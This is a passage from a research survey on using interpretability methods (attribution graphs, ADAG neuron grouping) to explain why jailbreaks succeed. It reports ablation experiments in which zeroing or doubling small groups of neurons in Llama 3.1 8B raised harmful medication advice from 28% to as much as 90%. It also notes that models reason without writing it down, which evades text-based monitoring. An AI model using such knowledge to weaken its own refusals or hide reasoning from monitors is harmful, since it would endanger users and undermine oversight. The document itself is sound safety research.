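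They suggest that successful attacks spread their effects over many features, so that the remaining features can compensate for the ones removed. This is possible, since redundant units can hide the effect of removing any one of them. But one of the successful attacks had only three emergent features. The intervention must have removed all three, and the model still complied, so at least in that case, the emergent features in the graph were not what kept the model from refusing.

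The cause may also lie in the 26 layers that the graphs do not cover, in attention, or in the error nodes. The features were chosen by activation, which, as Wagle and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect their effect on the output. There were also only four attempts, and even if such ablations restored refusal half the time, all four would fail about 6% of the time.

Their error-node test does not help to choose between these explanations. The average KL divergence from the original model's output distribution was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, where 0 is a perfect match. Wagle and colleagues present this as proof that the graphs are faithful, but the first number is small by construction. The second is more informative because it shows how poorly the features reproduce the output on their own.

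### Changing groups of units

If the effects of a jailbreak are spread over many units, an experimenter should change whole groups of units together. Swapping one group for another is a demanding version of this test, because the experimenter has to predict a specific new answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. After they suppressed a group of "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

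They formed these groups by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step and uses ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It records how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It scores each pair by the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A language model then writes a label for each group.

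They tried this on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They used 150 variants of the prompt that had similar meanings but success rates ranging from 0 to 88.5%. These variants allow a better comparison than Wagle and colleagues' pairs, because the request stays roughly the same while the outcome changes. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups and measured how each group's attribution correlated with success across the variants. Then they set a group's activations to zero, or doubled them, and generated 50 replies to the original prompt. When no activations were changed, 28% of the replies were harmful.

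| Label of the group | Neurons | Correlation with success | Harmful replies, group at zero | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

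Intervening on just thirteen neurons raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%. Some of that increase may reflect general damage, since 21% of the replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The evidence is clearer for the "ridiculous-to-introductory" group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, because removing it lowered the share of harmful replies and doubling it raised the share. Both groups changed the outcome in the direction their correlations suggested.

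Removing the other three had the opposite effect to the one their correlations suggested. Harmful advice disappeared when the "medication safety deflection" group was removed, although the group's higher attributions on variants that failed more often suggested that such advice would become more common. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the share of harmful replies, although its label and correlation both suggest that it promotes harmful advice. Plausible labels and correlations like the one Wagle and colleagues found for path rerouting can therefore suggest the opposite of the actual effect.

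One reason may be that the attributions explain the most likely first tokens of the reply, not its harmful content. Another is that a group can have several functions. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" group supports following instructions in general, so removing it would prevent harmful replies without affecting anything specific to the jailbreak. Like the transcoder graphs, their method does not trace how attention patterns form.

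### Where the approach stands

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint effort by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to replicate and extend the work on attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

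Both companies' interpretability teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

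Lindsey gives two reasons for studying models' internals that bear on jailbreaks. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only their text may miss problems. Incidents of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, have also increased, and investigators need to establish what caused them. Attribution graphs were designed to help answer such questions, but the team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction.
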